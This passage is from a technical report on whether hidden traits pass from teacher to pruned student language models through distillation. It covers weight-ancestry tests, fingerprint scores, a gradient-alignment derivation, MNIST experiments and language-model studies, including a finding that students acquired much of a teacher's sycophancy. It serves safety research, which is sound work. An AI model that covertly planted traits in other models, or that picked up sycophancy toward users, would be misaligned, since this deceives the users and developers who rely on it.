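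Real layers have thousands of neurons, which makes the test extremely sensitive. With 8,192 neurons, a correlation of 0.1 would have a p-value below $10^{-18}$. A tiny p-value therefore makes it nearly certain that two layers are related, but it doesn't mean they are very similar.

Zhu and colleagues checked the test on 21 models with the Llama 7B architecture. Combined over all layers, the p-value was below $10^{-307}$ for each of the 69 related pairs, while the p-values for the 141 unrelated pairs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as expected. The test also did not flag two models trained on the same data from different random weights, whose p-values were between 0.027 and 0.81 at four points in training.

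In another check, they replaced the MLPs in Vicuna 7B, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2 7B, one at a time with randomly initialized ones trained to reproduce the old MLPs' outputs. All 32 replacements still matched the corresponding layers of Llama 2, with p-values of about $10^{-26}$ or lower. So a match does not strictly prove that the original weights survived, because training can recreate similar neurons. Recovery distillation is much less likely to do this, since it trains the student only on the final logits and not on each layer's output. For trait transfer, it may not matter much whether the student inherited similar neurons or recreated them.

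### Which layers still match

Zhu and colleagues compared every layer of each of five pruned students with every layer of the model it came from. Two of the students are Sheared LLaMA models, which academic researchers pruned from Llama 2 7B and then trained on about 50 billion tokens with the ordinary next-token loss.

| Student | Source of its weights | Training after pruning | Layers matched | Cutoff for a match |
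|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B-Depth | Llama 3.1 8B | 94 billion tokens | 16 of 16 | $10^{-90}$ |
| Sheared LLaMA 2.7B | Llama 2 7B | about 50 billion | 32 of 32 | $10^{-90}$ |
| Sheared LLaMA 1.3B | Llama 2 7B | about 50 billion | 23 of 24 | $10^{-5}$ |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | up to 9 trillion | 28 of 28 | $10^{-4}$ |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | up to 9 trillion | 13 of 16 | $10^{-4}$ |

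The cutoffs differ, so the table can't be used to rank the students by similarity. Even the loosest cutoff, $10^{-4}$, is strict enough to make chance matches unlikely. Comparing the 3B model with the 8B model involves 896 pairs of layers, so about 0.09 matches would be expected by chance at that cutoff.

The Minitron student's 16 layers match exactly the teacher layers that NVIDIA reported keeping. The comparison used Meta's released model, whereas NVIDIA probably pruned a corrected version of it, so the resemblance survived both teacher correction and recovery distillation.

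After up to 9 trillion tokens of training, all 28 layers of Llama 3.2 3B still match a layer of the 8B model, in the original order. Layers 11, 17, 23 and 29 of the 8B model have no counterpart, so Meta apparently removed every sixth layer, starting with layer 11.

In the 1B model, every layer except 12, 13 and 14 matches a layer in the parent. Layers 1 to 6 match the parent's first six, layers 7 to 11 match its layers 9, 12, 15, 18 and 21, and layers 15 and 16 match its layers 31 and 32. If the spacing of three continued, the unmatched layers would correspond to parent layers 24, 27 and 30. Judging by this spacing, Meta probably kept those three layers too, and training then changed their MLPs until the test could no longer match them. If this inference is right, inherited structure can become undetectable in some layers while remaining obvious in others.

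The amount of training can't be the whole explanation. Meta gives the same upper limit of 9 trillion training tokens for the 3B model, which has no unmatched layers, while Sheared LLaMA 1.3B has one unmatched layer after about 50 billion tokens. Both students with unmatched layers are the smaller of their pair, so how heavily a model is pruned seems to matter at least as much.

Zhu and colleagues also used the pairing to see which neurons Meta kept in the first layer of the 3B model. The 8,192 kept neurons appear to be spread uniformly across the parent's 14,336 positions, so Meta didn't simply keep the first 8,192. This doesn't show that Meta chose at random, though. Neuron positions are arbitrary, so selecting neurons by importance, as NVIDIA does, would probably produce an equally uniform spread.

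### Do the hidden channels keep their arrangement?

The test pairs neurons, but the steering-vector account of subliminal learning depends on how the hidden channels are arranged. Recovery distillation does not directly preserve that arrangement.

Zhang and Goldstein (2026), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, give a reason to expect the arrangement to persist anyway. Rotating all of a model's hidden channels and adjusting every matrix to compensate leaves the outputs, and therefore the loss, unchanged. Gradient descent moves weights only in directions that change the loss, so it should not produce such a rotation. The argument is exact only under idealized conditions, and it doesn't hold strictly for AdamW, the optimizer that most developers use. It also covers only changes that leave the outputs exactly the same, so training can still alter the channels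 while it changes what the model computes.

Zhang and Goldstein test whether two models are related by comparing their embedding matrices. They find the rotation that best maps one model's token embeddings onto the other's, then check whether it pairs the channels one for one. For unrelated models, the best rotation should look random. They identified both Llama 3.2 1B and 3B as relatives of Llama 3.1 8B this way.

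Zhang and Goldstein deleted the embedding matrix of Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has 896 hidden channels. They replaced it with an all-zero matrix for a different vocabulary and continued training the entire model. After 1.6 billion tokens, only 110 channels lined up with the original ones. That number rose to 828 after 3.3 billion tokens and to all 896 after 4.8 billion. The new embeddings could have developed any arrangement of channels, but the inherited layers above them still used the old arrangement, so the new matrix had to match it.

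This makes it more plausible that a pruned student's channels still correspond to its teacher's after recovery distillation. But the Qwen model kept all its other weights and trained on only 12 billion tokens in total. Nobody has shown that a particular direction, such as the one for owls, survives both pruning and trillions of tokens.

### Similarity before and after retraining

The matching tests examine finished models. Sheared LLaMA's developers also released versions from immediately after pruning, so the effects of pruning can be separated from those of later training. *SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) reports three fingerprint scores, two of them taken from earlier work, for both the just-pruned and finished versions. A fingerprint is a summary of a model's weights or activations that its descendants should share. The table also includes CodeLlama 7B, an unpruned descendant of Llama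 2 7B with 500 billion tokens of further training on code.

| Comparison with Llama 2 7B | 2.7B, just pruned | 2.7B, retrained | 1.3B, just pruned | 1.3B, retrained | CodeLlama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuRef similarity (higher is closer) | 0.606 | 0.458 | 0.493 | 0.351 | 0.255 |
| REEF similarity (higher is closer) | 0.928 | 0.970 | 0.937 | 0.968 | 0.995 |
| SELF distance (lower is closer) | 11.0 | 9.8 | 23.3 | 16.8 | 12.7 |

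Retraining moved both students further from the parent as measured by HuRef, but closer to it as measured by the other two scores. The scores can disagree because HuRef compares products of weight matrices, which drift as training continues, while REEF compares the models' internal activations on the same texts. Pruning badly damages a model, and as the model recovers, it processes text more like its parent, even while its weights move further away.

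SELF uses the attention matrices of the first eight layers, but records only how strongly they stretch or shrink their inputs, not the directions in which they do so. Two models could have the same SELF fingerprint and still represent owls in completely different directions. SELF therefore provides the least evidence of the three scores about the steering-vector account.

REEF's high values also call for some caution. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* that with 200 sample texts and 8,192 channels, the underlying measure gives 0.976 for two sets of random numbers. After correcting this bias, they still found similarities of 0.61 to 0.80 between seven models with no common ancestry. Models trained on the same kinds of text apparently come to represent it in similar ways. A REEF score of 0.97 therefore does not mean that 97% of the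 parent survives, and the rise during retraining could partly reflect this convergence.

CodeLlama kept every layer, neuron and channel, but its HuRef score is lower than either retrained student's. By this measure, training on 500 billion tokens of code changed a model more than removing most of its weights and retraining on 50 billion tokens. CodeLlama is closest of all by REEF and between the two students by SELF, so the comparison isn't decisive. Still, it suggests that a long training run can separate a student from its teacher as much as pruning does, which is a reason to be less confident about Llama 3.2 than about Minitron.

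### The shrinking advantage of inherited weights

NVIDIA's experiments showed that pruned weights are a far better starting point than random ones during the first 1.8 billion tokens of recovery distillation. In *Small LLMs*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to as many as 500 billion tokens. They trained a parent with the Llama 3.1 8B architecture on 200 billion tokens, cut it to about 4.5 billion parameters with NVIDIA's depth and width methods, and retrained the pruned models. For each, they also trained a randomly initialized model of the same shape on the same data. The table shows the pruned student's lead over the randomly initialized model, measured by average accuracy on eight benchmarks for depth pruning and by language-modelling loss for width pruning.

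| Training tokens | Depth-pruned, lead in accuracy | Width-pruned, lead in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 10.9 points | 0.49 |
| 30 billion | 7.1 points | 0.32 |
| 50 billion | 3.7 points | 0.23 |
| 250 billion | 1.0 point | 0.07 |
| 500 billion | 0.8 points | 0.09 |

Most of the lead is gone by 250 billion tokens. The remaining lead is small, and Xu and colleagues ran each setting with only one ordering of the data, so the difference between the last two rows may be noise. Students cut from Meta's own Llama 3.1 8B followed the same pattern. If the trend continued to 9 trillion tokens, inheritance would make little difference to the abilities of Llama 3.2 1B and 3B. However, Meta also used distillation, which Xu and colleagues did not use and say might change their results.

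The pruned model's lead over a randomly initialized model of the same architecture also shrinks as pruning removes more, at least when it removes whole layers. After 50 billion tokens, a depth-pruned model that kept four of its 32 layers was only 0.7 points ahead, and one that kept two layers was 0.2 points behind. A width-pruned model that kept all 32 layers was still 5.1 points ahead after losing 81% of its parameters. Meta cut both layers and width to make the 1B model, so neither series directly predicts its result.

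These numbers don't measure how much of the teacher survives, because the pruned student's lead can vanish when the randomly initialized model catches up, even if the student's weights have barely moved. Two models can be equally good at answering questions and still have entirely different neurons and channels. By this evidence, Llama 3.2 3B probably gained little lasting ability from its inherited weights, yet all of its layers are still recognizable.

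Pruned weights can retain much of what the parent learned even when almost none of it is visible in the output. Immediately after width pruning, the student cut from the 200-billion-token parent had a perplexity above 36,000 on a set of Wikipedia articles, while the parent's was 9.0. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model has for the next token, so the student was useless as a language model. After retraining on 50 billion tokens, its perplexity returned to 9.0, compared with 11.2 for the randomly initialized model.

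### Why ancestry does not settle the question

Subliminal learning requires a student's weights to be close enough to its teacher's that learning to reproduce outputs unrelated to the teacher's trait also moves the student towards that trait. Tests of ancestry don't measure this closeness. Zhu and colleagues note that their test cannot distinguish a model's direct descendant from another model with the same ancestor, and Zhang and Goldstein say that theirs cannot tell which of two related models is closer to a third model.

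Signs of ancestry can remain in a model after it stops being useful. Zhang and Goldstein added random noise to the embedding matrix of Llama 3.2 3B, as large on average as the weights. The model's MMLU score fell from 54.1% to 26.0%, about the level of random guessing, but the score they use to detect ancestry stayed above 99% of its maximum. A method that still detects ancestry in a model this damaged will also detect it in a pruned student long after the student's computations have diverged from the teacher's.

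Shared ancestry does not guarantee similar behaviour either. Zhu and colleagues compared next-token probabilities and found that CodeLlama differs more from its ancestor, Llama 2 7B, than two unrelated models do. Cloud and colleagues' condition for trait transfer covers matching behaviour as well as a shared base, and CodeLlama has only the shared base. A pruned student trained on trillions more tokens could also behave differently from its parent, although learning from the parent's logits should keep their outputs closer.

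A hidden trait can fail to transfer even between two copies of the same model, as van der Weijden and colleagues found with Ministral 8B. Experiments that vary how far apart models are and measure the transfer directly give more useful evidence. The Pythia experiments in a later section do this with models that share a starting point but diverge during training.

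## What theory and small-network experiments say about partly shared weights

Cloud and colleagues proved that if a student starts from the weights its teacher had before acquiring a trait, one small training step to imitate the teacher cannot move the student away from it, whatever the training data. One step of the proof fails when the student is pruned. Experiments on small image classifiers give some idea of how much that matters.

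### One small step from the same start

Let $\theta$ be the weights that both models start from and $D$ the change that gives the teacher its trait, so the teacher is at $\theta+D$. The theorem assumes that $D$ is small and that the student, still at $\theta$, takes one small gradient descent step on the teacher's outputs for any inputs.

For small changes, a model's outputs respond almost linearly to its weights. Let $J$ be the matrix of these sensitivities, with a row for each output and a column for each weight. The trait then changes the teacher's outputs by about $JD$. The student still produces the original outputs, so $JD$ is also the error it has to correct. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its effect on that error, where $\eta$ is the learning rate:

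$$\Delta\theta_S=\eta\,J^{\top}JD$$

The inner product of this step with the teacher's change is

$$D\cdot\Delta\theta_S=\eta\,(JD)\cdot(JD)=\eta\,\|JD\|^2\ge 0$$

A square can't be negative, and this one is zero only if the trait has no first-order effect on the teacher's outputs for these inputs. *Learning Through Noise* (Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues, 2026) gives this derivation for a squared-error loss. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026) also covers losses that compare probabilities, such as the KL divergence in recovery distillation. For these losses, the square becomes the variance of the logit changes, weighted by the model's probabilities, which also can't be negative.

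Moving towards the teacher's weights does not guarantee that a student acquires the trait. If the teacher got its trait from one small training step on texts about owls, $D$ points in the direction that lowers the loss on those texts, so a small step with a positive inner product with $D$ also lowers that loss. This may not hold if the teacher has taken thousands of steps.

The proof works because the same sensitivities, $J$, describe how the teacher's outputs changed and how the student's weights respond. Two models with unrelated weights have different sensitivities, and the product of these can have either sign. Madl found that in small image classifiers that started from different random weights, the overlap was zero or negative in every direction tested, and the students did no better than chance.

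### The step a pruned student takes

The adaptation to a pruned student below is this report's own derivation, and no experiment has tested it. It assumes the teacher acquires its trait after pruning, so the student starts without any of $D$. If the teacher had the trait before pruning, the student could inherit part of it directly through the weights it keeps.

Let $P$ select the weights that pruning keeps. The student starts at $P\theta$, and $PD$ is the part of the trait's change that falls on the kept weights. The teacher's sensitivity matrix is $J_T$ and the student's is $J_S$. The student's matrix has fewer columns, and its columns for the kept weights differ from the teacher's because the signals from those weights now pass through a smaller network.

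Let $z_T$ be the teacher's outputs before it had the trait and $z_S$ the outputs of the newly pruned student. The student and a control student then take these steps:

$$\Delta_{\text{trait}}=\eta J_S^{\top}(z_T+J_TD-z_S)\qquad \Delta_{\text{control}}=\eta J_S^{\top}(z_T-z_S)$$

Subtracting them leaves the part of the step that is due to the trait, $\eta J_S^{\top}J_TD$. Its alignment with the kept part of the trait is

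$$\eta\,(J_SPD)\cdot(J_TD)$$

The first factor is the change that the kept part of $D$ would make to the student's outputs, and the second is the change that the whole trait makes to the teacher's outputs. Without pruning, the two factors are equal, so their product is a square. With pruning, the product is positive only if the kept part of the trait affects the outputs in broadly the same way as the whole trait.

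A linear model with three weights multiplies each weight by one input and adds the results. Suppose the input is (1, 1, 1) and pruning keeps the first two weights. If $D=(0.3,\,0.1,\,-0.1)$, the trait raises the teacher's output by 0.3, and the kept part would raise the student's by 0.4. The alignment, leaving out $\eta$, is $0.4\times0.3=+0.12$. If $D=(0.3,\,0.1,\,-0.6)$, the trait lowers the teacher's output by 0.2, but the kept part would still raise the student's by 0.4, so the alignment is −0.08. To match the teacher, the student lowers both of its weights, although the trait raised both of them in the teacher.

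A real student trains on many inputs, so the table repeats the second example with inputs whose three coordinates are each 1 or −1. Reversing all three signs gives the same product, so four of the eight inputs are enough.

| Input | Change in teacher's output | Change from the kept part | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | −0.2 | 0.4 | −0.08 |
| (1, 1, −1) | 1.0 | 0.4 | +0.40 |
| (1, −1, 1) | −0.4 | 0.2 | −0.08 |
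| (1, −1, −1) | 0.8 | 0.2 | +0.16 |

Half of the inputs push the student the wrong way, but the average is +0.10. In general, if the input coordinates have zero mean, no correlation with each other and equal variance $\sigma^2$, the terms that mix kept and deleted weights average out:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(J_SPD)\cdot(J_TD)\big]=\sigma^2\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{kept}}D_i^2\;\ge 0$$

If the trait were spread evenly over all the weights, NVIDIA's Llama students, which keep about 56% of them, would on average have 56% of the alignment of an unpruned student. Equal variance only simplifies the formula, but the lack of correlation is essential. If the three input values always rise and fall together, every input is a multiple of (1, 1, 1), and the alignment stays negative no matter how many inputs the student sees.

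A language model's hidden channels are certainly correlated, since PCA could hardly compress them otherwise. This is a reason to expect different results from Minitron, which deletes channels, and Mistral, which rotates them. When the three inputs always move together, PCA replaces them with a single channel along the diagonal, which preserves the trait's whole effect on the output. The alignment rises from −0.08 to +0.04, the same as without pruning. For a single linear matrix with zero-mean inputs, PCA always gives a non-negative average alignment, because principal components are uncorrelated. However, Mistral computes one rotation from the activations of all layers together, so the rotated channels can still be correlated within any one layer. In a network with many nonlinear layers, neither method guarantees a non-negative average.

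### The error that pruning leaves behind

Both students' steps also contain $z_T-z_S$, the damage done by pruning. Suppose the three-weight teacher starts with weights (1, 1, 2). On the input (1, 1, 1) it outputs 4, while the pruned student outputs 2. Adding the trait $(0.3,\,0.1,\,-0.1)$ raises the teacher's output to 4.3, so the student's error is 2.3, with 2.0 from pruning and 0.3 from the trait. About 87% of its first step therefore goes to repairing the pruning damage. In a language model the imbalance is probably much larger, since a newly pruned student can hardly write a sentence, while a preference for owls barely changes most of the teacher's outputs.

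Comparing the student with a control student removes the repair term exactly only at the first step. After that, the two students' weights differ slightly, so their sensitivities do too, and their repairs diverge. Repair also moves the student away from $P\theta$, where the derivation applies. By the time the student can answer a question about animals, moving in the direction $PD$ may no longer make it prefer owls.

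The formula is therefore least reliable when the student has recovered enough to have a measurable trait. It does show that a student whose weights all come from the teacher won't necessarily take a first step towards the trait, and that losing some weights doesn't by itself prevent that step.

### From one step to thousands

Cloud and colleagues also created a miniature version of subliminal learning that most of the later theoretical work uses. A small network classifies MNIST images, 28-by-28-pixel pictures of handwritten digits. It has ten class logits, one for each digit, and a few auxiliary logits that have no meaning. The teacher learns to recognize digits using only the class logits. The student starts from the same random weights as the teacher did and trains on images of pure noise to match the teacher's auxiliary logits. Although the student is not trained on any digit images or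 on the teacher's class logits, it classifies digits with accuracy far above the 10% expected by chance.

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, ran this experiment 100 times and compared the student's actual gradient with the gradient that would improve its digit recognition. The two pointed in broadly the same direction on 78% of steps but were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of only 0.0075. Students still reached an average accuracy of 55%. When Kitkana and Arora removed the component of each step that helped with digits, accuracy fell to 10%, while the students matched the auxiliary logits as well as before. The tiny alignment therefore caused the transfer.

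They also tested a proposed defence that holds the student's outputs close to their starting values early in training. It reduced the alignment in the first pass through the data, but final accuracy fell only to 49%. So if pruning only weakens the alignment, a long recovery distillation could still transfer a trait.

Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, explain mathematically how such a weak effect can build up. They split each change in the student's predictions into a part that keeps the form of a square, a part caused by the sensitivities drifting during training, and interference from the teacher's other training examples. They expect the drift and interference to average out like zero-mean noise while the square accumulates. But a pruned student has a mismatch from the start, and nothing in its first step has to be a square. If that mismatch consistently favours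 the wrong direction, more training makes it worse.

*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) gives a more general condition for training over many steps. The student moves towards the trait if the signal summed along its training path exceeds the size of the accumulated noise. This condition holds for any path, so it doesn't require identical weights, but predicting the outcome for a pruned student requires measuring both sums. For teachers and students built on different models, the paper also requires the student to respond to the teacher's signal as the teacher does.

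The theorem also requires the teacher to be close to the common starting point. In *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, Chauhan and Shah (2026) varied the teacher's learning rate, which changed how far the teacher moved from that point.

| Teacher's learning rate | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 91.9% | 56.8% |
| 0.0003 | 94.3% | 54.3% |
| 0.001 | 96.2% | 49.9% |
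| 0.003 | 96.6% | 27.5% |
| 0.01 | 94.8% | 10.4% |

The last teacher recognizes digits as well as the others, and Chauhan and Shah estimate that its auxiliary logits contain nearly as much information about the digits, yet its student learns nothing. The condition that the teacher's weights change only a small amount still allows fairly large changes. In a teacher trained at a learning rate of 0.0001, the first-layer weights changed by 41% of their original size, and transfer worked well.

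*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) reports the same rise and fall in trait transfer in ordinary and simulated quantum networks. A teacher that has barely moved from its starting weights has little to pass on, but if it moves too far, many different weight changes could imitate its outputs, and the student may find one that doesn't include the trait. Pruning the corrected teacher rather than the released model reduces this distance. But recovery distillation on trillions of tokens can move the student away from the common starting point, which probably matters as much as the teacher's movement.

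Chauhan and Shah also moved the two starting points apart gradually by adding increasing amounts of a random change to one of them. They measured how similar the trained networks' activations were using centred kernel alignment (CKA), the measure underlying the REEF scores in the previous section. Student accuracy fell smoothly as CKA fell, with a correlation of 0.98. About half of the transfer was gone at a CKA of 0.85, and all of it below about 0.70. In the learning-rate experiment, however, transfer had already collapsed at a CKA of 0.89. Because the threshold differed between experiments on the same small network, neither value should be applied to a language model.

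### Which parts the two networks must share

Brockers and colleagues tested whether the missing parts matter when a student inherits only some of its teacher's weights. They gave parts of the MNIST student new random weights before training. The network has two hidden layers, followed by a class head and an auxiliary head that compute their logits from the same hidden channels.

The student learned less with a new first layer, a new second layer or both, but transfer recovered once there were enough auxiliary logits. A new auxiliary head nearly stopped the transfer. With a new class head, accuracy stayed at chance no matter how many auxiliary logits there were. Accuracy has to be at chance on average in that case because the student's class head never trains, so it stays random and assigns the digits random labels even if the student's hidden channels match the teacher's perfectly.

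The student didn't need the teacher's architecture either. When the two models shared only their heads, digit recognition still transferred to students with one hidden layer fewer or an extra layer, and to a convolutional network. Students with very narrow first layers couldn't reproduce the teacher's outputs, and those with very wide first layers memorized the noise images.

Brockers and colleagues conclude that compatible output heads matter more than a shared starting point. This is consistent with Li and colleagues' finding that a student performed at chance when it started from different random weights than its teacher, because that student's head was different too. The table lists the experiments that report exact accuracies.

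| Change to the student | Accuracy without the change | Accuracy with it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| New random weights throughout | 75.2% | 9.5% | Li and colleagues |
| Hidden layer frozen, auxiliary head trains | 75.2% | 8.4% | Li and colleagues |
| Heads frozen, hidden layer trains | 75.2% | 73.1% | Li and colleagues |
| New class and auxiliary heads | 64.3% | 9.3% | Chauhan and Shah |
| New auxiliary head only | 64.3% | 38.0% | Chauhan and Shah |
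| First layer frozen | 42.3% | 15.2% | Chauhan and Shah |

The hidden layers must be trainable, while the heads mainly need to stay compatible. Each of Chauhan and Shah's results comes from five runs, and their unmodified students scored 42.3% in one set and 64.3% in another, so small differences between rows mean little. They saw less damage from a new auxiliary head than Brockers and colleagues did. One possible reason is that they used only three auxiliary logits. In Brockers and colleagues' tests, accuracy with a mismatched head at first fell as the number of auxiliary logits increased.

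Brockers and colleagues also worked out what happens when the auxiliary head is only slightly wrong. If $r$ is the size of random errors in the head relative to the size of its weights, the expected cosine between the student's first step and the teacher's change falls to at most

$$\frac{\cos_0}{\sqrt{1+r^2}}$$

where $\cos_0$ is the cosine with an identical head. Errors half as large as the weights would leave up to 89% of the original alignment. The formula holds only for small errors. With larger ones, the matrix linking the teacher's change to the student's step is no longer symmetric enough to guarantee a positive result, which is the same failure as in the derivation for pruned students.

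### What this means for the output head of a pruned model

A language model's single output head has to serve as both the auxiliary head and the class head. Brockers and colleagues suggest treating the rows for tokens in the training data, such as numbers, as the auxiliary head, and the rows for tokens that express the trait, such as "owl", as the class head. By that analogy, each kind of pruning has a different effect.

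Depth pruning keeps the whole output head, so the student's rows for numbers and for owls both start out compatible with the teacher's. Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B-Depth has lost half its layers, but that may not prevent hidden traits from transferring. The MNIST student also had half as many hidden layers as its teacher, one instead of two, and didn't inherit that layer from the teacher. If head compatibility were all that mattered, the depth-pruned model would be the more likely of NVIDIA's two Llama students to pick up hidden traits, even though it is the weaker language model.

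Width pruning shortens every row of the head by a quarter. This does less damage than random errors because the student's hidden state loses the same channels, so the remaining weights still multiply the channels they were trained for. The relations between tokens should also largely be preserved. If the channels were chosen at random and contributed about equally, deleting a quarter of them would typically change the cosine between two tokens' rows by about 0.01. In a real model a few channels may dominate, in which case the effect depends on whether pruning keeps them.

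Rotation changes the head and the hidden channels in matching ways. Two rotated rows keep almost the same relation to each other, except for whatever lay in the directions PCA discarded, so the head can still compute nearly the same logits.

If the developers of the smallest Ministral and the Llama 3.2 students built the shared matrix from the parent's embedding matrix, the student's output rows didn't come from the parent's head. In the MNIST experiments, this would prevent trait transfer because the class head never trains. Recovery distillation trains every row, including the one for "owl", so it could make an incompatible head compatible again.

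### How many hidden channels does a trait need?

Li and colleagues also tested a language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 3,584 hidden channels. They gave the teacher a preference for cats. A student trained on the teacher's number sequences named cats in 91.1% of answers, compared with 2.9% for a control student. They then trained new students to match the teacher's hidden state directly, using only a random selection of channels.

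| Channels matched | Share of all channels | Answers naming cats |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 14% | about 88% |
| 2 to 5 | below 0.15% | 50–63% |
| 1 | 0.03% | about 6% |

The teacher itself named cats in 90.1% of answers. A preference like this apparently leaves traces in most channels, which favors transfer to a width-pruned student because pruning removes only some of them. But Li and colleagues' students were complete copies of the original model. They learned from only a few of the teacher's channels, but could use all 3,584 of their own to express a preference for cats. The experiment therefore shows that a few channels are enough to transmit the preference, but not that a student with missing channels could express it. Matching hidden states is also a more direct form of training than matching logits.

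Li and colleagues argue that the output head is not a bottleneck in language models because it produces far more logits than there are hidden channels. In their MNIST experiments, student accuracy rose steeply as they increased the number of auxiliary logits from one to ten, then levelled off. Llama 3.1 8B has about 31 times as many logits as channels, and width pruning increases that ratio. They also make the stronger claim that the head passes on every direction equally well, but this assumes that its rows are random. In a trained head, related words have similar rows, and Madl found that this similarity can itself carry a trait.

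### Traits in the head and traits in the body

Madl trained teachers to favour a single token, such as "seven" or "owl", then trained copies of the original model to match the teacher's full probabilities, leaving that token out of the loss. On neutral prompts, the students' probability for the omitted token rose from about 0.00007 to about 0.5 in Pythia-410M and to about 0.6 in Qwen3.5-0.8B. The preference for "seven" transferred through other number words, because their rows in the output head are similar to the row for "seven". A student that learned to raise the probabilities of "six" and "eight" therefore raised the probability of "seven" too.

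Two tests support this explanation. Removing the 100 most similar tokens from the loss cut the missing token's probability from 0.49 to 0.03, while removing 100 random tokens of similar frequency made no difference. Editing the student's row for the token so that it no longer overlapped with its neighbours reduced the probability below 0.001, while an equally large random edit had no effect. The data still carried some meaning, because a teacher that favours owls also raised the probability of "eagle". When Madl used number sequences, the missing token's probability reached only about 0.017, which was still over 100 times its starting value.

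To pick up traits of this kind, a pruned student mainly needs an output head in which related tokens still have similar rows. All three pruning methods should largely preserve this structure. Madl argues that models trained on similar text develop it anyway, so such a trait might not depend on inherited weights at all.

When Madl removed words that signal agreement or correction from the loss, students still acquired about 63% of the teacher's sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. Unlike the transfer of preferences for single words, this transfer depended mostly on the body of the network (everything except the output head), and removing neighbouring tokens didn't stop it. Pruning does most of its damage in the body. Depth pruning deletes whole stages of the computation that determines when the model agrees, while width pruning distorts every stage a little. A pruned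 student could therefore acquire its teacher's favourite animal but not a conditional behaviour. Misalignment is presumably closer to sycophancy than to a favourite word, but Madl didn't test it.

### Noise that both models share

Pruning damages a model, but damage alone doesn't seem to prevent subliminal learning. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to the weights of Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, then used the same noisy model as both teacher and student. The noise's standard deviation was 10% of each weight matrix's in Gemma and 15% in Llama, with the attention weights left unchanged. The shift in animal preferences grew to 1.9 times its size without noise in Gemma and 1.3 times in Llama.

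Hadley and Gultepe take this as evidence that traits transfer through accidental connections, such as those between owls and certain numbers, and that noise strengthens these connections. The student and teacher must share the connections, and adding the same noise to both gives them more in common. Pruning changes only the student, removing some accidental connections that the teacher still uses and adding distortions that the teacher doesn't have. Hadley and Gultepe did not test adding noise to the student alone, which would bear directly on pruning.

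The theorem does suggest that traits should be able to pass between copies of the same pruned model. If a developer gives one copy of a finished Minitron model a preference and trains another copy on its outputs, the theorem applies without adaptation because both copies started from the same weights. This holds however badly pruning damaged the model they came from.

### Why MNIST may be a poor guide

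In most of the MNIST experiments, the noise images have independent pixels, each with a mean of zero. The linear derivation guarantees a non-negative average for such inputs, so the experiments are almost ideal for transfer between partly matching networks. Recovery distillation, by contrast, uses ordinary text, whose activations are strongly correlated.

The kind of input also affects trait transfer in language models. Li and colleagues distilled a teacher with a preference for cats into three students that started from the teacher's weights. The students showed the preference in 90.8% of answers when the teacher had continued random numbers, 63.1% when it had responded to gibberish, and 34.3% when it had answered medical questions. Recovery distillation uses a mixture of web text and code, which is broader than medical questions, so its figure could fall anywhere in that range or outside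 it.

Zhang and Chen made the MNIST test more like ordinary distillation. They trained a network on both digits and pictures of clothing, then taught the teacher to confuse trousers with sandals. The student started from the teacher's weights before that change and was trained only to match the teacher's digit logits on real digit images. A very narrow network transferred about 41% of the confusion, wider ones transferred less, and a convolutional network transferred almost none. Zhang and Chen attribute the difference to how much of the teacher's change shows in the outputs the student is trained on. If a teacher's outputs on ordinary text show as little of a hidden trait, recovery distillation may fail to transmit it even to an unpruned copy.

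Other findings from MNIST clearly don't carry over to language models. Brockers and colleagues found that transfer breaks down when the hidden state is very wide, typically above about 1,000 channels, because random drift spoils the heads. Qwen2.5-7B has more than three times that many channels, yet subliminal learning works well in it. The MNIST networks also start from random weights, whereas language models start from trained ones. And the MNIST student acquires the teacher's entire skill, while a language model that comes to prefer owls changes very little.

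Meta also used two teachers, and the MNIST experiments offer only limited evidence about how that affects trait transfer. When Chauhan and Shah averaged the auxiliary logits of two independently initialized teachers, one of which shared the student's starting weights, accuracy fell from 64.3% to 34.8%. With five teachers, it was 19.8%. If Meta averaged the logits of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, the larger model could have diluted any hidden trait of the smaller one. But the two Llama models learned from similar text and probably agree far more on meaningless outputs than randomly initialized networks do.

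The theorem assumes plain gradient descent on all the weights, but Blank and colleagues found no transfer when they trained every weight of three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 3). They did find it with LoRA, but only when they used an adaptive optimizer, which scales the step for each weight separately. Plain gradient descent reached a similarly low loss without passing on the trait. These results don't contradict the theorem, which guarantees only that the first step won't point away from the teacher and sets no minimum size for that step. The pattern isn't general, since Tang and colleagues obtained transfer without LoRA or an adaptive optimizer in the much smaller Pythia-160M.

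## Language-model experiments across initializations, sizes and families

Digit classifiers are at best a rough guide to the models that developers prune. Tang and colleagues ran a comparable test on language models, training tens of thousands of small students and varying whether each shared its teacher's starting weights, training text, text order, size and architecture. Some of the teacher's preference transferred in every combination, but when students trained on number lists, transfer was far stronger between identical models than between any others. Researchers working with larger models have mostly found little or no transfer between different models. No student in these experiments was made by pruning its teacher, so the results can only suggest a range for how much transfer to expect in pruned students.

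### Counting the students that beat every control

Most experiments use Pythia-160M, a 160-million-parameter model from the research group EleutherAI, and versions of it retrained from different random weights or on the same text in a different order. A second set uses OLMo models with about a billion parameters, trained on three different text collections. All of these are base models, which continue text but can't follow instructions. The researchers therefore measured each model's preference for the target animal by giving it 50 unfinished sentences, such as "My favorite animal species is the", and averaging the probability of that animal as the next token.

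The hard-label experiments follow the owl recipe. The researchers fine-tuned a teacher to complete similar sentences with one animal, had it continue lists of numbers, and used LoRA to train a student on 10,000 of the continuations. The control students' numbers came from the teacher's base model before this fine-tuning.
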